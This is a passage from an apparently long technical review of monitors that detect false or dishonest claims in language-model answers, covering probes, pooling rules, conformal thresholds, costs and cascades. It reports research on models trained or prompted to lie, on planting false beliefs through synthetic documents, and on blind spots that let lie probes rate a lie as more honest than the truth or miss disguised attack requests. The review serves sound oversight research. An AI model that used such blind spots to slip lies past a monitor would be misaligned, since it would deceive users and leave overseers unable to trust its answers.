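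However, switching an existing probe from the mean to the maximum may not help. Fujikawa and Sato found that taking the maximum of the raw activations, before the probe had extracted any features, did worse than taking the mean in 9 of 12 tests on short answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted linear probes to the last token of each text, then used them to score every token and took the maximum. Taking the maximum did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, and lowered AUROC on truthfulness by up to 0.10. Developers should therefore train a probe with the same rule for combining tokens that the monitor will use.

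### Longer answers cause more false alarms

If a verifier wrongly flags each true claim with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an answer with *m* true claims is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

If a verifier wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in an entirely true answer is 41% for 5 claims, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50. To keep that chance at 5% for a 20-claim biography, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims. A stricter threshold for flagging would achieve this, but the verifier would also miss more false claims.

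The same arithmetic applies to entities. At the 10% false positive rate that Obeso and colleagues used to test their probes, a rule that rejects an answer for one flagged entity would reject nearly every correct answer with 50 entities.

False alarms on different claims are rarely independent, though. If a search finds little about an obscure person, the verifier can wrongly flag many true claims at once. Suppose 80% of biographies are about well-documented people and 20% are about obscure people, and the verifier wrongly flags 2% of true claims in the first group and 42% in the second. The average false alarm rate is still 10% per claim, but only 47% of error-free biographies with 20 claims would trigger an alarm, compared with 88% if false alarms were independent. Nearly every error-free biography of an obscure person would trigger one, as would about a third of the others.

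If the false alarms always occurred together, the rate for the whole biography would be 10%, the same as for a single claim. However the errors are related, the biography's rate can't exceed the sum of the rates for its individual claims, so a limit of 0.25% per claim keeps the rate for 20 claims at or below 5%. When false alarms tend to occur together, this limit is stricter than necessary, which reduces recall.

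Dependence also affects how many bad answers the monitor catches. If an answer has five false claims and the verifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will flag the answer 97% of the time. If all five come from one misconception that the verifier shares, it may catch all of them or none, and the chance of flagging the answer stays at 50%. An answer with a single lie gives the verifier only one chance to catch it.

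Qiao and colleagues measured how false alarms vary with answer length. They divided correct short answers into four groups by length and used a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers. The rule based on the least confident word wrongly flagged 25% of the shortest group and 77% of the longest. For word pairs, the rates were 30% and 71%. Perplexity, the averaging rule, wrongly flagged 57% and 54%, so its false alarms were frequent but did not increase with length.

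An average can have the opposite problem, because it is less stable when there are fewer tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) simulates a detector of AI-written text that averages a score over all tokens. With a threshold that flags 1% of 200-token human-written passages, the detector flagged 29.5% of 10-token ones. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought false alarms back to 1%, but the share of AI-written 10-token passages it caught fell from 52.5% to 4.3%. The simulation also includes a correlation of 0.3 between neighboring tokens, which makes an average over 400 tokens only as stable as one over about 215 independent tokens.

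Length can also make a rule look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods. The maximum score tends to rise with length, so a rule that uses it may do well in a test for this reason alone. Qiao and colleagues checked their rule by comparing responses of similar length from the same task and model in RAGTruth. It ranked the hallucinated response as riskier in only 52% of pairs, hardly better than guessing.

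### Pooling over very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested pooling rules on much longer texts. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not lies or factual errors, and are applied to the user's input instead of the model's answer. The results show how pooling affects a small signal in a very long text, but not how well any probe detects dishonesty.

The researchers made the test inputs by combining requests with whole code repositories. They put each harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. The harmless inputs contained ordinary coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted in the table, the researchers had trained the probes only on short inputs and set the thresholds without long ones.

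| Rule | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted mean | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long inputs too | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum, trained with attention weights | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum, trained with the maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

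The formulas above simplify the probes in the last five rows of the table, except for the moving average, which uses a linear probe. The maximum-based probes score each token in several ways and add up the highest score from each. The selected probe uses attention weights within each window.

Mean pooling missed almost everything because the request was such a small part of the input. If a request of 100 tokens scores 0.9 and the other 900,000 tokens score 0.1, the request raises the mean by less than 0.0001.

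With attention weights, this problem still occurs, but only in longer answers. In the biography example, the passage with the false claim scored 0.38 with attention weights. If the biography had 4,000 tokens and still only one false claim, the score would be 0.14. Training on long inputs largely solved the problem for the attention-weighted probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

The maximum-based probe trained with attention weights missed no attacks but flagged 43.97% of the harmless inputs. Training with the maximum instead reduced this to 7.76%. However, a larger probe with 20 sets of token scores, also trained with the maximum, flagged 82.14%. With each additional set, stray tokens are more likely to raise the total. Results for some maximum-based probes also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

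Among the rules in the table that used only short training data, the selected probe had the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms on long inputs, but it was weaker on other inputs. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them. The moving average missed 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues also combine the selected probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases.

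A long answer is usually far shorter than the inputs in the cyberattack tests, so one false claim makes up a larger share of it. The mean should therefore trail the maximum by less, as it did in the tests by Fujikawa and Sato, where the gap was at most 0.12 AUROC. But a monitor that reads an AI agent's entire working history could have inputs as long as those in the cyberattack tests.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

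Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit α. Suppose a monitor may wrongly flag at most 5% of error-free answers. Its developers collect *n* error-free answers, score each with any aggregation rule, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a limit of 5%, *k* is 95. If a new error-free answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is 5%. Because the method ranks whole answers, it doesn't matter how the claims or tokens within them depend on each other. The guarantee covers false alarms only and places no limit on how many lies the monitor misses.

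Mohri and Hashimoto use the same idea to remove doubtful claims from an answer, a method they call conformal factuality:

1. Split each of *n* calibration answers into claims, give every claim a confidence score and label it by hand.
2. For each answer, find the highest confidence of any false claim. A threshold above this value would leave only true claims.
3. Sort these *n* values and use the one in position *k* as the threshold.
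4. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and have a model join them into a text.

The guarantee is that

probability(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 20%, at least 80% of the edited answers should therefore contain no false claim. This is a much stronger guarantee than 80% of the claims being true. With 50 calibration answers, the threshold is the 41st value. A 99% guarantee would need the 51st value, which doesn't exist. That guarantee requires at least 99 calibration answers.

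Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five new answers to the same prompt. For biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers with no false or unverifiable claims from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

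They also describe a version that guarantees, with probability 1 − α, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true. They found that this looser target brought only small gains.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, but poor scores make the method delete more claims. Suppose a third of the calibration answers contain a false claim that the model repeats in every new answer, like the wrong year in version A. These false claims get the highest score, so an 80% guarantee would require removing every claim from every answer. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often led to empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had been given a document containing the needed facts.

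The guarantee is also an average over all answers. An 80% guarantee could mean 95% for well-known people, if they make up three quarters of the subjects, and 35% for the rest. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) explains that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without strong assumptions, so it calibrates for groups, such as questions from different areas of medicine. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference*, each group has its own threshold, and small groups lose more claims because their thresholds have to be stricter.

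Any mistakes in the labels carry over into conformal factuality. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the method also assumes an answer is factual exactly when each of its claims is. Version C, whose claims are each true but misleading together, would therefore count as correct.

The most fragile assumption is exchangeability, meaning that new answers and calibration answers could swap places without changing the statistics. A new model, different questions or a different way of splitting claims can break it. When Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims from GPT-4 and applied the threshold to answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the guaranteed level, especially on mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible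 false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data restored the guaranteed level but left many more answers empty.

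## Whether a probe detects falsehood, disbelief or something else

A probe may give a claim a high score because the claim is false, because the model disbelieves it or is uncertain, or because the text is improbable. The probe may also be reacting to a prompt that asks for dishonesty, whatever the model then writes. A good AUROC doesn't show which of these the probe detects.

### What each reading predicts

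Versions A and B of Ruth Alder's biography both wrongly date her degree to 1931. The model that wrote version A had learned that year, while the model that wrote version B had learned 1934 but wrote 1931 to fit its prompt. The table shows how the false claim should score under each interpretation of the probe, compared with ordinary true claims by the same model.

| What the probe responds to | Version A | Version B |
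|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | High | High |
| The model disbelieves the claim | Low | High |
| The model is uncertain | Low | Low |
| The text is improbable | Low | Low, because the prompt makes 1931 likely |
| The context asks for dishonesty | Low | High, if the model recognizes that the prompt requires a false date |

A probe that separates versions A and B could be detecting either disbelief or a request for dishonesty, since both would produce the same difference. Following version B's prompt with the true year would help to tell them apart. A probe that detects disbelief should then give a low score, while one that detects the request should still give a high score.

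A fact-checker can't tell the two versions apart because their wording is identical. A probe trained on factual errors reads the model's activations, which may differ between the versions, but its training labels mark both claims as false, so training pushes it to score them alike. It could also miss both claims if most errors in its training data were guesses, because it may have learned to detect uncertainty, and neither model is uncertain about the year.

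A probe trained on simple true and false statements would probably pass version A, because such a probe follows what the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A probe of this kind then usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity.

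The probe made the same mistake on models that had no extra training but were given the false fact in a persuasive system prompt. But these models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it. A prompt can therefore make a probe classify a claim as true even if the model would give up that claim when challenged. This could cause a probe to miss the lie in version B, although Alder's prompt is much less forceful than the ones in the experiment.

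### Models that play people with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested probes on models playing people who deny basic facts. The researchers gave three models 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions on which the role's beliefs conflict with the facts, once in the role and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 short answers.

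In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. All the false answers therefore come after a role prompt and all the true ones after the assistant prompt, so a probe can separate them by detecting which prompt was used. The second test prevents this by placing both true and false answers after the role prompt.

Three more tests set the truth against something that usually accompanies it:

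- Likelihood. The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in every test pair.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance. The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the correct answer breaks the rule by using parentheses, "(13)", and the wrong one obeys it, "[11]".

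The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and a new one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe scores every true answer as more honest than every false one, and 0 means the reverse.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
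| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: simple facts and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

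All five earlier probes did worse than chance on compliance, so they tended to rate a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less honest than a wrong answer in the right ones. In version B, the prompt calls for the false answer, 1931, instead of the true one, 1934, so a probe with this flaw could score the lie as more honest than the truth.

The flaw depends on the model as well as the training data. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama but 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B. Developers therefore have to repeat such tests for every model they monitor.

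Moving an answer to a new prompt doesn't by itself explain the low scores under the role prompt. The true answers there came from a different prompt, so the researchers checked whether this mattered by placing both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991.

Whether 0.328 is a failure also depends on whether a model takes on the beliefs of the character it plays. If a model playing a flat-earther does believe in that context that the Earth is flat, then saying the Earth is round is a lie by Cooney and colleagues' definition, and the probe is right to flag it. This argument doesn't apply to the compliance test, which involves no role.

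The new probe's training data include questions with prompts that tell the model to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No". The labels are still based on the facts, so the probe can't succeed by detecting obedience or likely text. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore expected. The result with the role prompts is better evidence, because the probe's training data included no such roles.

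On Gemma 3, however, its AUROC fell to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers followed the role prompt. There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 under the role prompts.

### When a truth probe turns upside down

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe's training data can produce an AUROC near zero. A score that low therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

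In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt sets a secret flag to 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the flag's value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes every round, so a probe can't simply learn which letter means 1.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the flag using only conversations with allies. In these, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. The labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals the two are opposites, so

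AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on the model's last layer in cases with allies was then tested in cases with rivals. Its average AUROC was 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still readable from them and the first probe was ranking it backwards.

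The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. It also relies on known lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

Probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions face a related problem. Their label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If the model lies at rate *d*ₕ under the honest instruction and *d*ₗ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the label matches actual lying in a share of cases equal to

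½ × [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ].

With rates of 4% and 90%, they match in 93% of cases. When the model obeys more often, the labels record lying more accurately, but fewer examples can show whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

Training a new probe for each prompt can also make the model appear to have changed internally. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. One probe, trained under a single instruction and then kept fixed, had an AUROC of 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14. Probes retrained for each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080, although both had perfect scores on allies.

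Because the flag is in the prompt, a probe could be detecting a stored copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu used a version where the model had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. On Gemma 2, a probe trained on both groups was at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the model, which suggests it was detecting a value the model had computed. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version.

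A value that a probe can read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily influence the model's answer. Adding the direction found by the probe to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The experiment used only one-character answers, so its results may not apply to longer ones, such as a biography with 20 claims.

### Whether one direction covers several kinds of truth

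*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests how well linear probes transfer between kinds of truth. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a statement by how far the model's activations for it lie along that direction. If models had one general direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of truth should work on the others.

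They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behavior. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. Two kinds of lying were different:

- Sycophantic lies. The model answers a science question, then sees it again from a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer. If the model switches to that answer, it counts as a lie.
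- Inverted expectations. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as the lie, because it defies the request.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these. For inverted expectations, a probe that tracked the literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither. The probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance.

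Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that general and specific directions both exist, and that training on one subject can miss the general ones. To find the specific directions, they removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe was accurate on its own subject but close to chance on others.

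This explains how one probe can transfer widely and still fail on a new kind of lie, but it doesn't show that the general direction represents truth. A probe that handles inverted expectations has to classify a true statement as a lie under one prompt and as honest under another, so it must also use information about the context.

The sycophantic lies may not be lies either, since a model's belief may change when it defers to an expert. Ying and colleagues found that, in the 70B model, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies before chat training and 0.62 after it. Chat training may make the model represent sycophantic lies differently from other lies, or make it more likely to accept what a user says.

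The same problem with labels arose in a study of detectors that are not probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and more varied training data didn't help. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, about 25% of them changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some supposed lies were changes of belief caused by the prompt. If so, a detector may have learned to detect a change of context.

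### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

A probe for factual errors may add little to a measure of the model's confidence based on the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters.

Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probes on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.752, against 0.671 for the best probe, and on Pythia-6.9B it scored 0.761 against 0.660. The probe's one advantage was that it could give a score before the model had written any of the answer, though its AUROC on Qwen at that point was 0.630.

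Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model, at any of six strengths. This is weak evidence about what the direction represents, because a model that never learned the answer can't produce it just because its activations shift toward "true", and they steered at only one position and one layer at a time.

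The comparison provides little evidence about larger models. Roy and colleagues tested none above 7 billion parameters, and six of their seven models had no training as chat assistants. On trivia questions with Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues clearly beat perplexity, another measure based on token probabilities. That probe had far more training data and easier questions, so model size may not explain the reversal. Still, the result shows that confidence does not always beat probes.

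Neither method would help with version A if it only measured uncertainty, because version A gives the wrong year with high confidence. To show that a probe detects more than uncertainty, researchers should test it on confident mistakes and on true statements in which the model has low confidence.

### Whether there is a belief to detect

These experiments assume that models have beliefs that a probe could read. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have such beliefs as an open empirical question, but argue that existing probes would not find them. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with simple true and false statements, then tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance. Adding some negated statements to the training data helped surprisingly little.

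Later research has partly answered this. Jayabahu describes a 2024 study which found that probes trained only on affirmative statements mix a general truth direction with one that depends on negation. The study also found that training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions.

Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they can establish, and such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. The probe may therefore be detecting one of these properties instead of truth, and training it on more data of the same kind can't rule this out. Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's confidence. Training adjusts the probe to predict labels, so an output of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model is 90% sure.

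Smith and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is how to tell what a chat model believes. People usually infer a belief from an action and a desire. If a hungry dog walks to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. A chat model's desires are unclear, and all it can do is produce text. When its statements in two conversations conflict, it isn't obvious which one expresses its belief.

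Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. The model wrote its reply like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

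Lies may also share no feature that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack without representing it internally. The program finds each move through a separate search, and the pattern exists only in the resulting moves. The success of probes trained on several kinds of lies is evidence against this for those kinds, but not for others.

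One reply uses a definition that Smith and colleagues themselves accept, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. Slocum and colleagues turn this idea into tests. They checked whether the model used the false baking temperature when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also checked whether the model defended the claim in a debate and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

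The tests don't always agree. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Belief defined this way comes in degrees and can vary with the situation. Validating a probe with the activation test would be circular, so researchers need evidence from behavior instead.

For version B, researchers could ask the model how old Alder was when she graduated, have it write a timeline of her life, or ask it to find errors in a text that gives 1931. If the replies consistently imply 1934, it is useful and testable to say that the model believes the year is 1934. Cooney and colleagues caution that different beliefs can produce the same behavior. They also warn that researchers who write the start of the model's reply and include part of the answer may change the belief they want to measure.

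### What a monitor can report

A high probe score is evidence that part of an answer resembles examples in the probe's training data. If the probe was trained on search-based labels, a high score on a date suggests that the date resembles details that searches failed to confirm. If it was trained on lies, a high score suggests that the answer resembles those lies. Neither score is enough to conclude that the model believes the year was 1934.

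A monitor could make a stronger report by asking the model about the degree in several neutral ways in a new conversation. If the model keeps answering 1934, the monitor can report that the biography contradicts the model's usual answer, even if the probe raised the flag for the wrong reason. This contradiction doesn't show that the model intended to deceive, because the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

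The weight a lie probe's flag deserves depends on which other explanations its developers have tested. The hidden-goal test of Hollinsworth and colleagues rules out the wording of a denial as the explanation, because the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. But the stress tests with roles and compliance did not include their probes. The "Did you lie?" probe failed the compliance test on Llama, so asking a follow-up question is not enough protection.

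A low score justifies reporting only that the monitor found no sign of the kinds of lies it was tested on, not that the answer is honest. A probe that tracks compliance or the prescribed answer, rather than honesty, can give a lie a lower score than the truth.

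## Accuracy, cost and delay compared, and using both methods together

A fair comparison would run a search-backed claim pipeline and a whole-passage probe on the same long answers, then score both against labels that neither method had influenced. Literature searches found no such study. Zheng and colleagues compared six search-backed systems with one another and with models that could not search, but did not test a probe. Studies of lie probes mostly compare them with other probes, with monitors that read the text, or with the model's self-report.

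### What separate tests can show

The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues and VeriFastScore were tested separately, so their figures don't support a ranking. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of true entities, the probe caught 72% of the false ones in Llama 3.3 70B's answers. On its own data, VeriFastScore caught about 62% of the unsupported claims. If 32% to 41% of all the claims were unsupported, as in the two parts of the original data, its Macro-F1 of 70.55% implies that it also rejected about 20% of the supported ones. In these separate tests, the probe seems to have caught a larger share of errors with half the rate of false alarms.

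But the two tests used different answers and different units. In one, Claude labeled entities after searching the web, and in the other, VeriScore, which also uses search, labeled claims. Each figure therefore measures how closely a detector agrees with one particular checker, and can't show that a probe is more accurate than that checker.

### The nearest thing to a shared test

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested a whole-passage probe and several text-based checkers on the same 2,700 responses from RAGTruth. Models had written these responses with source documents in their prompts, and the task was to find responses containing anything the documents did not support. The probe uses activations from a separate open "observer" model, not from the model that wrote the response. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished response, and the probe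 scores its average activations over the response's tokens.

The table shows F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. LettuceDetect is a small model that marks unsupported spans of text. The times for MiniCheck and the prompted model are blank because they were measured on different hardware.

| Method | AUROC | F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 | |
| Asking Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.239 | |
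| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| Average of LettuceDetect and the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The probes ranked the responses better than LettuceDetect, but LettuceDetect had a higher F1 at the fixed threshold and could also show which words were unsupported. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two methods miss different errors. The probes also worked better than asking the models directly. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of four observer models whether a response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC of its answers was at least 0.166 lower than that of the probe on the same model.

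The test conditions gave the probe an advantage over MiniCheck. The probe was trained on 15,090 labeled responses from the same benchmark, while MiniCheck is a general-purpose checker and had to check each response as a whole instead of claim by claim. Every method also received the relevant documents, so the test leaves out the search for evidence, which takes much of a claim pipeline's time.

The results also depend on how common errors are. Overall, 34.9% of responses contained something unsupported, but for the two models with a rate near 10%, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40. Lies are probably even rarer in ordinary use.

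### What each method needs

Some differences follow from how the methods work and need no shared test.

| Method | Unit scored | Access to the model | Outside evidence | When the result arrives | Locates the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim verification | Claim | Text only | Search results or a fixed source | Seconds to minutes after the answer | Yes, to the claim |
| Resampling | Claim or sentence | Ability to request new answers | None | After several more answers | Yes, to the claim or sentence |
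| Whole-passage probe | Whole answer | Activations | None | After the answer, or before it starts | No |
| Token-level probe | Token or entity | Activations | None | As the model writes | Yes, to the word or name |
| Claim probe | Claim | Activations from reading the claim | None | After the splitting step | Yes, to the claim |

A probe can check a closed model's text by using the activations of an open model that reads it. The "None" entries for probes don't cover training, because the labels used to train hallucination probes usually come from searches.

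*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the two times at which a probe can score a whole answer. A probe that runs before the answer starts can save the compute needed to generate a bad one. But it can only estimate how risky the question is, because there are no claims to check yet.

### Searches and waiting times

Zheng and colleagues counted the searches each pipeline made, averaged over their two test sets.

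| Pipeline | Searches per answer |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.90 |
| FIRE | 37.69 |
| FActScore | 35.88 |
| VeriScore | 19.18 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.14 |

These counts exclude calls to language models, which can be just as numerous. To check a single claim, SAFE can make eight model calls and five searches. Two of the model calls rewrite the claim and check its relevance, five write search queries and one gives the verdict. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls to verify the claims.

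Rajendhran and colleagues timed two of the pipelines on 200 answers. VeriScore took an average of 21.4 seconds to search and 83.0 seconds to run its models, about 104 seconds in total. VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5 seconds, or 23 in total. They report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster, but these averages give a ratio of about 4.5. Searching takes more than half of VeriFastScore's time, so a faster model alone could not cut the average below 13.5 seconds.

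Han and colleagues found that the search-based checker that comes with LongFact costs about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two thirds of it for searches. At that price, checking the 20 claims in Ruth Alder's biography would cost about 13 cents.

### What a probe adds to the model's own work

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number in a token's activation vector. In Llama 3.3 70B the vector has 8,192 numbers, so the probe needs about 16,000 operations per token. The model needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. The probe therefore adds about one part in 8.5 million to the model's computation. Scoring all 400 tokens of the biography takes less than a twenty-thousandth of the computation needed to generate one token.

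This estimate holds only if the probe uses activations that the model computes anyway. The probe of Rathmayr and colleagues takes less than half a millisecond, but the observer first has to process all the text, which accounts for nearly all of the 60 to 198 milliseconds in the table. A LoRA probe that runs as a separate monitor also has to process the whole answer again. The follow-up question that Hollinsworth and colleagues use adds much less computation, because the model only processes two short additions to the conversation.

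Han and colleagues report that their claim probes need up to 100 times less computation than resampling. This figure does not compare the probes with searching. The largest saving is over a graph method that uses ten extra answers from Llama 3.1 405B. They describe the probe's computation as one forward pass per claim, meaning the model reads the claim once. In describing this count, they don't mention the earlier step in which GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims, although they call that step a computational bottleneck.

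Every method in the comparison needs the splitting step, so including it would add the same amount of compute to each total and make the ratio between them smaller. Suppose the probe takes 1 unit of compute, resampling takes 100 and splitting takes 10. With splitting included, the totals are 11 and 110, so resampling takes 10 times as much compute as the probe instead of 100 times. Splitting changes the ratio most when the probed model is small, because the probe then takes little compute.

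### Paying for labels and changing models

Probes take little compute to run, but training them requires labels, which cost money. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 labeled samples, mostly long answers that Claude had checked against the web. For three other models, 2,000 long answers each were enough for LoRA probes to reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89. Han and colleagues' claim probes needed only 1,508 to 4,469 labeled claims, which would cost about $10 to $30 at the price above.

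Labeling an answer to train a probe costs about as much as checking it claim by claim. A probe therefore recovers its cost, excluding developers' time, once it has replaced as many checks as there were answers in its training data.

An ordinary probe is useless on a new model because its weights fit the old model's activations, but the labels can still be useful. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as on Mistral's own, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Developers can have the new model read the old labeled answers, record its activations and fit a new probe. For the 15,090 responses in *Grounding Probes*, this took 14 to 50 minutes per observer model.

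A probe on a separate observer can stay in use when the model that writes the answers changes. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC on that model by only about 0.02. But the observer must stay the same, down to the numerical precision of its calculations. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precision in training and testing, and the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

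Labels for lies are harder to reuse with a new model. If a label depends on what the original model believes, researchers have to establish the new model's beliefs before they can apply it.

### Passing uncertain cases to a slower checker

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every case and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap detector selects. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends this arrangement for claim checking, with a fast screen that picks out cases for searches or expert review. One common version uses two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂, for the probe's score *s*:

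- If *s* ≤ *t*₁, the monitor accepts the case.
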